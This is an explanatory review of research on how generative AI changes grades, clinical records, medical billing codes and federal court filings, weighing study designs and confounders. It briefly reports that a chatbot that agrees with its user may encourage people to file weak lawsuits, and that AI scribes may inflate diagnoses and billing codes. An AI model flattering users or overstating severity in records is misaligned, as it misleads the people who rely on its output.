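*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses records of individual students at a leading Israeli university, so it can compare the same student's grades across courses. It classes a course as AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade came from at-home coursework, at-home exams or presentations, and as AI-incompatible if at most 10% did. About 37,000 students took these courses. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, grades rose about 1 point (out of 100) more in AI-compatible courses than in AI-incompatible ones, and in the second year 1.3 to 1.5 points more. The effect was largest among weaker students, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%.

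Chirikov objects that take-home and exam-based courses differ in many ways besides whether students can use AI. Students returned to classrooms after the pandemic at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and the two kinds of course may have adjusted differently. He measures exposure to AI by the tasks in a course instead of by where students are assessed. Among the Israeli courses, the AI-compatible ones averaged 36 students and a grade of 90, while the others averaged 78 students and a grade of 84. When Hausman and colleagues matched each AI-compatible course with a similar AI-incompatible one, the estimates fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 points, and those for the second year were no longer statistically significant. Chirikov's design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because writing courses may also have recovered from the pandemic differently from laboratory courses.

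Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, deal with the pandemic directly. They studied 1,391 courses at a large public university in the American Midwest and used 2019 syllabi to measure how much of each grade came from work done out of the instructor's sight. Let *β*₁ be the change in grades from before the pandemic to after ChatGPT, comparing a course graded entirely on such work with one that had none. Let *β*₂ be the same comparison for 2020 to 2022, and let *λ* be the share of the pandemic's effect that lasted. The effect of AI is then

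*β*₁ − *λβ*₂

The paper estimates *β*₁ at 0.01 grade points and *β*₂ at −0.06. If none of the pandemic's effect lasted, AI raised grades by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all of it lasted, AI raised them by 0.07, which is statistically significant. Because the share that lasted, *λ*, is unknown, the paper concludes only that AI's effect is probably smaller than 0.11. It argues that the effects are similarly small at all three universities and that the other two studies make too much of them.

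Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also tested whether grades still sort students by ability. Before the pandemic, students with 100 more points on the SAT, a college entrance test, earned grades about 0.21 points higher than others in the same course. After ChatGPT's release, this link weakened no more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in others. This is reassuring for employers who use grades to identify people who were academically strong at 17, but it is weaker evidence about learning. If an assistant raised everyone's essay marks by the same amount, the link with SAT scores would survive even if nobody had learned anything from the course.

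The three studies also differ on which work AI can do. Hausman and colleagues count presentations as AI-compatible, Zumel Dumlao and colleagues group them with closed-book exams, and Chirikov uses them as a case where AI should have little effect. Each choice is defensible, because a student can have an assistant write her slides and script but may still have to answer questions alone.

### Results after a year with AI

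Results in later courses could show whether students kept what they had learned, as they did in research on professors at the Air Force Academy. Hausman and colleagues compared the second-year course grades of students who entered university before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who had taken AI-compatible introductory courses when ChatGPT was available scored about 0.9 points higher in later courses where they could again use AI.

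In a raw comparison, students with early experience of AI scored 9.2 points lower in later courses where they could not use it. Almost all of that gap came from differences between the courses, and after adjusting for these it was about 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Hausman and colleagues conclude that early experience with AI undermines the skills students need when working alone, but their evidence for this is considerably weaker than their evidence that students improve at AI-assisted coursework.

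### Trials with unaided tests

Studies of whole universities measure what happens when AI becomes available to everyone, while experiments can give AI to some students and then test all the students without it.

| Study | Students | Unaided outcome | Result with AI | Where the exam came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | About 1,000 | Closed-book mathematics test | 17% lower with ordinary ChatGPT, no difference with a hint-giving version | The experiment's own sessions |
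| Contractor and Reyes, Middlebury | 211 | Knowledge test on a new topic | 0.27 standard deviations higher | Made for the study |
| Rojas, Amherst | 57 | Exams in an economics course | No detectable difference | The course's own exams |

The gain that Contractor and Reyes found is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. Strömberg and colleagues describe another positive result, from a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. First-year physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The comparison is demanding because the alternative was good teaching rather than no help.

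The positive trials used tools or conditions that made it harder to skip the work. The Middlebury students studied in supervised sessions, and the Harvard tutor followed principles of good teaching. The Chinese students chose their own tools and worked at home. After more than five months with AI, 81% of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any student without it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. These users may have differed from the faster ones in other ways, such as having stricter parents, so this does not prove that spending more time would have protected the faster users' scores.

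Restricting access to an AI tutor does not always help students learn. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that students with restricted access sent a burst of questions as soon as they could use the tutor, and learned less effectively than those with free access. The gains from free access were largest among students who knew less at the start and those who were less prone to procrastinate.

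Rojas used real course exams, and his study shows that homework can be a poor outcome measure when AI is freely available. Homework scores were high in both sections, probably because students in the section that was not encouraged to use AI could still use it at home. Homework scores therefore could not have shown a difference between the sections, whereas exam scores could at least have shown a large one.

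Chirikov's estimate shows how much substitution could distort a trial that used ordinary grades instead. Grades within a typical course at his university had a standard deviation of 0.74 points in 2022, so a rise of 0.12 points is about 0.16 standard deviations, more than half the learning gain at Middlebury. A grade effect that looks small on a transcript could therefore make a useless tutor look moderately helpful, at least in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding.

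### Is using AI the skill that matters?

One objection to treating marks earned with AI's help as contaminated is that graduates will have AI at work, so a grade for assisted work may predict their job performance better than an exam taken without AI. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes universities as both places of learning and institutions that certify competence. If that competence is producing good reports with the tools available, AI's help is a legitimate part of the result.

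Some evidence supports the objection. The later-course gains in Israel suggest that students get better at working with AI. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* examined a graduate course on time series analysis in which two groups could each use AI in one of their two midterms. Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students were adequately prepared, so in that course an AI-assisted mark still depended partly on what the student knew.

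But an assisted grade is useful to an employer only if it distinguishes people who work well with AI from those who don't. In the most exposed Texas courses, grades within a course moved closer together as the average rose, making that distinction harder. Students may also have unequal access to the best tools, as Chirikov points out, so a grade can partly reflect which assistant a student could afford. Employers who want graduates to notice an assistant's mistakes also need to know what those graduates understand without it. Teachers and students disagree about how much AI experience will help at work. In surveys at the Israeli university, students rated the expected effect on productivity at 2.96 on a scale from −5 to 5, while faculty rated it at 0.61.

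The objection is therefore a good argument for testing AI-assisted work deliberately, with the same tools for everyone and tasks too hard to pass with a pasted AI answer. An ordinary homework mark is still not evidence of learning, because it does not show which skill earned it. Universities should not supervise everything, however. Chirikov notes that a timed exam can't test whether someone can research a long essay or build a piece of software. He suggests asking students to document how they worked, justify their choices and answer questions about the result. An examiner could then judge the finished project and use the student's answers to find out how much of it they understand.

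## Clinical records and insurance claims

A patient's file, like a transcript, mixes entries made in very different ways. Some record an event or a measurement, while others record what a clinician thought. The more judgement and writing an entry involves, the more easily an assistant can change it without changing the patient's health. That gives a rough order, from the hardest records for an assistant to influence to the easiest:

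1. Deaths and hospital admissions. It takes almost no judgement to record that someone died. Admission is a decision, so a cautious assistant could raise the number by sending in people who would have recovered at home.
2. Laboratory values. A machine measures the haemoglobin in a blood sample, but a clinician chooses whom to test, and an assistant can influence that choice.
3. Prescriptions. The entry shows what the clinician ordered, but the assistant may have proposed the drug, and the patient may not have needed it.
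4. Diagnosis codes. A clinician or a coder fits the patient's condition into a standard category, which may affect payment. Borderline cases can go either way.
5. Free-text notes. An assistant can write the whole entry.

How close a record is to the real result can depend on the question. A prescription is close if a clinic wants to cut unnecessary antibiotics, but it is only an intermediate step if the clinic wants to know whether patients recovered.

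### The AI Consult trial

Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult thoroughly enough that most of these records can be compared. Its patients usually see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. As an officer fills in the electronic record, AI Consult sends the text to a language model, GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal and advice that the officer can ignore.

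Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the AI tool (52) or without it (51), and analysed 9,347 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

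Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew which officers had the tool. Two family physicians independently reviewed a summary of each reported event, with the officer's group removed, and a third decided when they disagreed. The outcome therefore came from outside the record in which AI Consult operates. The separation was imperfect because judging whether an officer missed a diagnosis takes some information about the original visit. The tool could also have prompted officers to tell patients when to come back, which would add return visits without making anyone sicker.

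Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. In these raw figures, the odds of failure were about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it, so the tool looks slightly harmful. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, this odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which points towards a benefit.

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily produce such gaps. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

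| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but looks worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model gives every clinic and every officer a separate baseline, so it relies much less on comparisons between clinics. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

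The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the other. That is a small share of the 9,347 patients, but with only 196 failures in the trial, the missing patients could affect the result if many of them had become worse.

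### Better notes and similar outcomes

The trial's other results can be ordered by how much judgement and writing each record contains. For the notes, an odds ratio above 1 means better ratings with the tool.

| Record | Result with the tool and without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and admissions | 0.3% and 0.4% of patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Laboratory tests | 5.1% and 5.8% of patients at risk of diabetes had a test | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
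| Prescriptions | 42% and 46% of patients with fever had correct antibiotic treatment | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Diagnoses | 4.7% and 5.5% of adults had a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Notes | Reviewers rated the recorded diagnosis more appropriate with the tool | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |

Only the notes clearly improved. Reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the note, so a better note doesn't necessarily mean that the patient received better care.

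Agweyu and colleagues take the recorded diagnoses and plans as evidence of better care. They may be right, since an officer who writes a better plan may also carry it out. The prescription data don't confirm this, although the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients. The spending data offer some support, since antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the tool group and the language model cost $0.04 per patient, but the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

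Officers often disregarded the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed it in only 195 cases. The trial's intention-to-treat result may therefore understate what the tool could achieve if officers followed its advice.

Such entries can be hard to interpret. Officers with the tool classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, while officers without it classed 54%. The lower figure could reflect worse detection, if officers overlooked patients at risk, or better detection, if the tool identified some patients as already having diabetes and so moved them out of the "at risk" category. Agweyu and colleagues suggest the second explanation.

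Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups, among the 826 patients who completed the survey. Patients never saw the tool's screen, and visits took about the same time in both groups, so satisfaction ratings would probably not have changed even if diagnosis had improved.

### What the physicians in the earlier study read

The earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported more favourable results for almost the same tool. A group of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 of its 39,849 visits for errors. They read the documentation of each visit (the history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan) but did not see the patients. AI Consult checks this same documentation and prompts officers to complete it.

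The physicians did not know that the study involved AI, but the tool still affected the text they read. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, compared with 10% to 16% for investigations, treatment and diagnosis. History-taking errors would be expected to fall more if part of the improvement was in the writing, because a reader can't tell whether the officer didn't ask a question or just didn't type the answer. If an officer who always asks about allergies starts recording the replies, physicians will stop counting an error even though the visit is the same.

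Some of the improvement was probably real. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes without it, and they prescribed inappropriate medicines less often. A different prescription is a real change in care, even if the reviewer relied on the note to decide whether it was appropriate.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. In the AI group 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not respond. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The study suggests that patients went elsewhere when they felt they had not been given the medicine they needed. A researcher using insurance claims might count visits to other clinics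 as a sign of failed treatment, when some of them reflect dissatisfaction with appropriate care.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the earlier study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI had no role in that trial's design or analysis, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

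The two studies may be consistent with each other. About 98% of the trial's patients avoided treatment failure whether or not their officer had the tool, so correcting an officer's mistake may often make no difference within two weeks. The notes may also have improved more than the care. Both explanations could be true, and the physicians' ratings can't distinguish between them because the physicians based them on the notes.

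### Scribes and the price of a visit

AI Consult comments on notes that officers write. An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to check. Some scribes also suggest billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a survey in which 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. The report also finds few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with 238 physicians, users of two commercial scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

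In the United States, the contents of a clinical note help determine the bill. Clinicians bill an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complex their decisions were or how long they spent. For a hospital stay, a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move the patient into a better-paid category. Coding intensity is the degree of severity or complexity recorded in the diagnosis and visit codes on medical bills. It rises if patients are sicker, clinicians start recording conditions they used to leave out, or bills are exaggerated.

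The best comparison of physicians with and without AI scribes comes from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in billing among adopters with the change among other physicians. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The study measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, uses to price physicians' work.

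Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than expected from the other physicians' trend, worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. UCSF puts the weekly increases at 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits, so extra visits could account for roughly half of the extra billing, and the rest would come from billing more per visit. Physicians chose whether and when to adopt a scribe, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as a decision to work more efficiently.

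Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. This shows that insurers found the claims acceptable, but not that the claims were accurate. When an insurer checks a code against the note, the same scribe may have helped produce both. Holmgren and colleagues say that further research must determine whether the additional RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more severe illness or more complex care than the patient's case justifies).

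### Rising codes across health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looks at claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, all six billed a growing share of visits at the higher levels. For new patients, the smallest increase was from 51.3% to 64.8%, and the largest was from 60.5% to 80.0%.

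These figures provide little evidence about scribes. The analysis has no comparison group, and it starts years before scribes became common. The coding rules also changed in 2021, giving less weight to documenting the history and examination and more to medical decision-making or time. Trilliant's earlier research found that higher-level codes had also become more common nationally between 2018 and 2023, in physicians' offices, urgent care centres and emergency departments.

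Trilliant, a market intelligence company, considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. But health systems face the same payment rules and can buy similar software, so each could come to exaggerate its bills by drifting towards higher codes, without consulting the others or intending to deceive anyone.

The evidence from hospital stays is more specific. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, compared diagnoses with treatment in Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They looked at maternity patients coded for anaemia caused by acute blood loss. Severe cases may need a blood transfusion, which also appears in claims.

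| Maternity admissions | Anaemia code, start to end | Transfusion, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia codes grew by more than 30% | 4.0% to 12.3% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% to 8.2% | 1.1% to 1.1% |

The fast-growing group had about 20 transfusions for every 100 anaemia codes at the start and about 10 at the end, while the ratio in the other hospitals stayed near 14. The drop suggests that hospitals in the fast-growing group had begun coding milder cases or women who did not have the condition.

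The first group also started well below the others, so part of its increase could be overdue correction. That could explain a rise to 8%, which would have brought it level with the others, but the further rise to 12.3% is harder to explain this way. But Wennberg and colleagues selected the hospitals by their growth, so the group would tend to include hospitals with unusually low figures at the start or unusually high ones at the end.

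One Blue Cross plan audited maternity charts at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the strongest evidence of inflated coding in the analysis, but the hospital system was an extreme case, the insurer carried out the audit, and the paper does not report how many charts the insurer audited.

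The link to AI is even weaker, because claims don't show which software a hospital used. Wennberg and colleagues rely instead on the timing of the increases and on press releases about adoption. They also cite research that found rising coding intensity between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of the coding. *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, published in RACmonitor, which covers hospital billing, notes that documentation specialists commonly find this anaemia when they review maternity charts. A hospital that started such reviews could have produced the same increase without AI.

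The wording became more certain as the claim spread. In *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wrote that $663 million in inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending "may be linked" to more aggressive coding. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's news service (HFMA, 2026) then summarized the research as finding that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

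### Under-coding corrected or severity inflated

Clinicians have good reasons to under-code. A busy doctor may treat a patient's cough without recording the diabetes that made the drug harder to choose. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, argue that such omissions are common and that higher billing after a scribe arrives often reflects details that were previously missing. In one oncology practice they cite, scribes raised the number of documented diagnoses per visit from 3.0 to 4.1. On this reading, the new records are more accurate than the old ones.

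The other reading is that the draft turns a patient's passing remark into a diagnosis, or a mild problem into a complicated one, and the clinician approves it without much thought. This would also be consistent with the increase from 3.0 to 4.1 diagnoses. Insurers favour this explanation, and some have acted on it. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them.

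The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals, rejects the accusation. AHA's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, that coding rules have changed and that AI makes coding more precise. The shift of simpler cases could explain increases in both inpatient and outpatient severity. When a patient who is healthier than the average inpatient but sicker than the average outpatient moves to outpatient care, the average severity of both groups rises.

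Other parts of the reply are less convincing. The AHA cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of severity, as evidence that patients are sicker. But hospitals' billing categories determine that index, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. An ageing population also doesn't explain why anaemia codes for new mothers tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

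Every party to this dispute has money at stake:

- Hospitals and physicians earn more from higher codes when insurers pay by the visit or by the stay. UCSF's researchers were studying their own institution's revenue.
- Companies that make scribes and coding tools advertise the extra income. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that promises $13,000 a year per clinician.
- Insurers save money if they can pay hospital claims at a lower level. Blue Health Intelligence, which produced the Blue Cross analysis, is a licensee of the association whose members pay those claims.
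- Trilliant sells market intelligence about health care, so it has a commercial interest in research that the industry will notice.

Insurers' interests reverse in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans more for members with more recorded illness. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined high-risk diagnosis codes from one Blue Cross plan for 2018 and 2019. Medical records did not support the codes in 247 of 271 sampled cases, each covering one member for one year. The auditors chose codes that were likely to be wrong, so the plan's overall error rate was probably much lower. The audit doesn't weaken the evidence about hospitals, but it is a good reason not to rely on either hospitals or insurers alone.

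### Evidence that could settle it

The two readings predict different results when someone compares the codes with evidence that the scribe did not write.

| Check | If scribes corrected under-coding | If scribes inflated severity |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests of newly coded patients | Most meet the clinical criteria | Many fall short |
| Independent coding from the recording of the visit | Agrees with the bill | Gives a lower code |
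| Diagnoses that don't affect payment | Also become more common | Change little |
| Old charts coded again by specialists | Contain many missed diagnoses | Contain few |

For anaemia, the blood test is the best of these checks, because a machine measures haemoglobin. The recording is more useful for the many other diagnoses that have no such test. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. These audits need stored audio, and GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. The check on diagnoses that don't affect payment is only suggestive, because a company might design an accurate scribe to look mainly for those that do.

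None of these checks shows whether the scribe caused the change. To find out, a health system could randomly assign physicians to use a scribe or not, record both groups' visits with consent, and have independent coders work from the recordings without knowing who had the scribe. Higher bills in the scribe group would mean that the scribe had corrected under-coding if they were closer to the independent codes, or inflated severity if they were further away. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* randomized physicians in this way, but its purpose was to measure writing time and burnout.

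Insurers and hospitals care which reading is right because it determines who owes whom money. Both readings cause the same problem for a researcher who wants to know whether patients benefited. The codes changed while the patients' health did not, so *d* is above zero even if the new codes are more accurate.

When an AI scribe records more diagnoses, it can distort even comparisons of outcomes it can hardly influence, such as deaths. Because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, researchers often compare the number of deaths with the number predicted from patients' recorded diagnoses. Suppose 30 of a hospital's 1,000 patients die each year, as their diagnoses predict. The hospital then buys a scribe, which records more illness in the same kinds of patients, and the predicted number rises to 36. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths falls from 1.00 to 0.83, so the hospital appears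 much safer although just as many people died. Holmgren and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because they adjusted for illnesses recorded in the year before each visit, and scribes may have helped write some of those records. It would be safer to adjust only for diagnoses recorded before anyone had the assistant.

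## Court outcomes

Since ChatGPT's release, many more Americans have sued in federal court without a lawyer, and court records show how their cases end. Insurers sometimes challenge what an AI scribe has written, but such challenges are normal in a lawsuit, because the defendant has an incentive to dispute the plaintiff's documents and a judge decides who is right.

### What a docket records

A docket is a court's running list of what happens in a case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, publishes a database that codes who had a lawyer, how far each case got and how it ended.

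| Entry | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Someone brought a claim | Whether the claim has merit |
| Procedural stage | How far the case got, such as whether the defendant had answered | Why it stopped there |
| Dismissal | The court ended the case without a judgment for the plaintiff | Whether the claim was weak, badly presented or in the wrong court |
| Settlement | The two sides agreed to stop | The terms, which could be a large payment or almost nothing |
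| Judgment | The court ruled for one side | Whether the ruling was right and whether the loser paid |

Even a judgment is weak evidence that a claim had merit if nobody contested it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. They found that 4% of the cases had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted judgment, and that the amount was too high in another 10%.

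As with other records, whether a court ruling is independent depends on the question. If a tenant wants to keep her home, a ruling that lets her stay is very close to the real result, even if the assistant's drafting is the reason she won. But persuasive drafting can push *d* above zero if the question is whether her claim was sound. An assistant can also change who sues, which is a bigger problem with court data.

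### Complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs who represented themselves ("pro se") brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards.

To find out what happened to these cases, he collected 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from civil rights and a mixed group called "other statutory", two categories where self-representation had grown sharply. He matched 97% of the complaints to the court database.

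Cohen-Sasson used the plaintiffs' writing to infer whether they had used AI, because nobody had asked them. He ranked each complaint on three features that earlier research links to AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its three ranks averaged above the 75th percentile. Some complaints met this threshold before ChatGPT's release, so he subtracted the earlier share from the later one. Among later complaints written without a court template, the increase was 13.9 percentage points.

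The most convincing check on this proxy is how often the three features occur together. Before ChatGPT, all three were strongly present in 2.1% of complaints, 1.33 times the rate expected if they were unrelated. Afterwards, all three were strongly present in 8.3%, 2.60 times the expected rate, which suggests a common cause. The share of flagged complaints also rose with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence because many other things rose over the same years.

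The subtraction gives a reasonable estimate for complaints as a group, but it can't correct the label on any one complaint. A complaint may be flagged because its writer is careful, even if she never used AI, or go unflagged although its writer asked a chatbot to explain the law before writing it herself. The study therefore compares complaints that look AI-drafted with all others, including those written with AI help that left no trace in the text.

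Among complaints written without a template after ChatGPT's release, Cohen-Sasson found these differences:

| Measure | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% of 47 | 8.4% of 333 |

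"Dismissed" excludes settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped. The gap in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* = 0.006), but the gap in win rates could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.635). The percentages work out to 3 wins among the flagged cases and 28 among the others, and one more win would have put the flagged group slightly ahead, at 8.5%.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for why complaints with more citations did worse. Federal judges ask whether the stated facts make a claim plausible, and a chatbot may be better at adding citations than at setting out the facts. People may also file weak claims they would once have abandoned, because drafting is easier and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may encourage them. If weaker claims explain the worse results, AI did not reduce anyone's chance of winning with a given claim.

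The study is associational, meaning that it shows which outcomes go with AI-like drafting but not what the drafting caused. It compares the raw dismissal rates of two groups that differed in other ways:

- Plaintiffs appearing in the sample for the first time filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, and newcomers may make more procedural mistakes.
- The flagged share ranged from 14.9% in the Ninth Circuit, one of the regions into which the federal courts are divided, to 33.3% in the Tenth. If judges dismiss more cases in the regions with more flagged complaints, the national gap could mislead in the same way as the raw failure rates in the Nairobi trial.
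- Flagged complaints tend to be more recent, and the recent cases that have already finished are disproportionately those that ended quickly.

The paper does not report pre-ChatGPT dismissal rates for complaints above and below the threshold. Comparing them would be a useful test, because if the gap already existed then, it came from the kind of person who writes this way.

### Outcomes across the federal courts

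*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, March 2026) examines all self-represented parties instead of trying to identify those who used AI. It covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% from 2005 to 2022 and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

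Their outcome figures cover only cases that ended within 180 days of filing, so that recent cases have had as long to finish as older ones. The slower cases this leaves out may turn out differently.

| How the case ended | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed it | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | About 23% |
| The self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

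Other accounts disagree about how to interpret these numbers. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes outcomes as largely unchanged, as Shah and Levy do. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that self-represented people are "losing 6% less" and settling more often, and suggests that their results may be improving.

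The rise in dismissals offset half of the six-point fall in losses. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79% to 76%, and settlements rose by three points. This could be an improvement, but only if the new settlements were worth having, and the docket doesn't show their terms.

The figures also combine plaintiffs with defendants, for whom a dismissal is a good outcome. Between 2015 and 2022, only the defendant lacked a lawyer in 18.5% of self-represented cases. By 2025 that share had fallen to 8.8%, because the number of self-represented plaintiffs had almost doubled. If defendants are more likely than plaintiffs to lose outright, this shift would reduce the share of losses even if neither group did better.

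Shah and Levy's stable totals are consistent with Cohen-Sasson's higher dismissal rate. About 17.5% of the finished cases in his comparison were flagged. If the dismissal rate for flagged cases were 7.5 percentage points higher than for the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.3 points, which could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

### Other explanations for the rise

If AI assistants brought people to court who would otherwise have given up, comparing win rates would miss the benefit of any relief those people won. It therefore matters whether AI caused the increase in filings. Neither paper claims to prove that it did, and Georgetown Law objects that the evidence is weaker than Shah and Levy suggest.

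Its first objection is that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. But in the case database, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in 2019 to 12.5% in 2021 and returned to 14.1% in 2022, so the early rise only restored the pre-pandemic level. In 2025 the share reached 19.9%. (These figures run higher than the courts' published totals, which are the source of the 16.8% above.) Cohen-Sasson estimates that the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by 0.08 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3.0 points a year afterwards.

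Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tested the trend with a difference-in-differences comparison of prisoners' petitions and other civil cases in the same 89 court districts. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the other civil cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after they removed the earlier trend. All three work for micro1, a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, but the court data are public.

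The second objection is that economic hardship caused the increase. Household debt was rising, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. This would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found that cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Hardship should also have increased the share of self-represented plaintiffs who qualified for a fee waiver, but Cohen-Sasson found that this share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Hardship could still explain part of the increase, because some families may have too little money for a lawyer but too much to qualify for a waiver.

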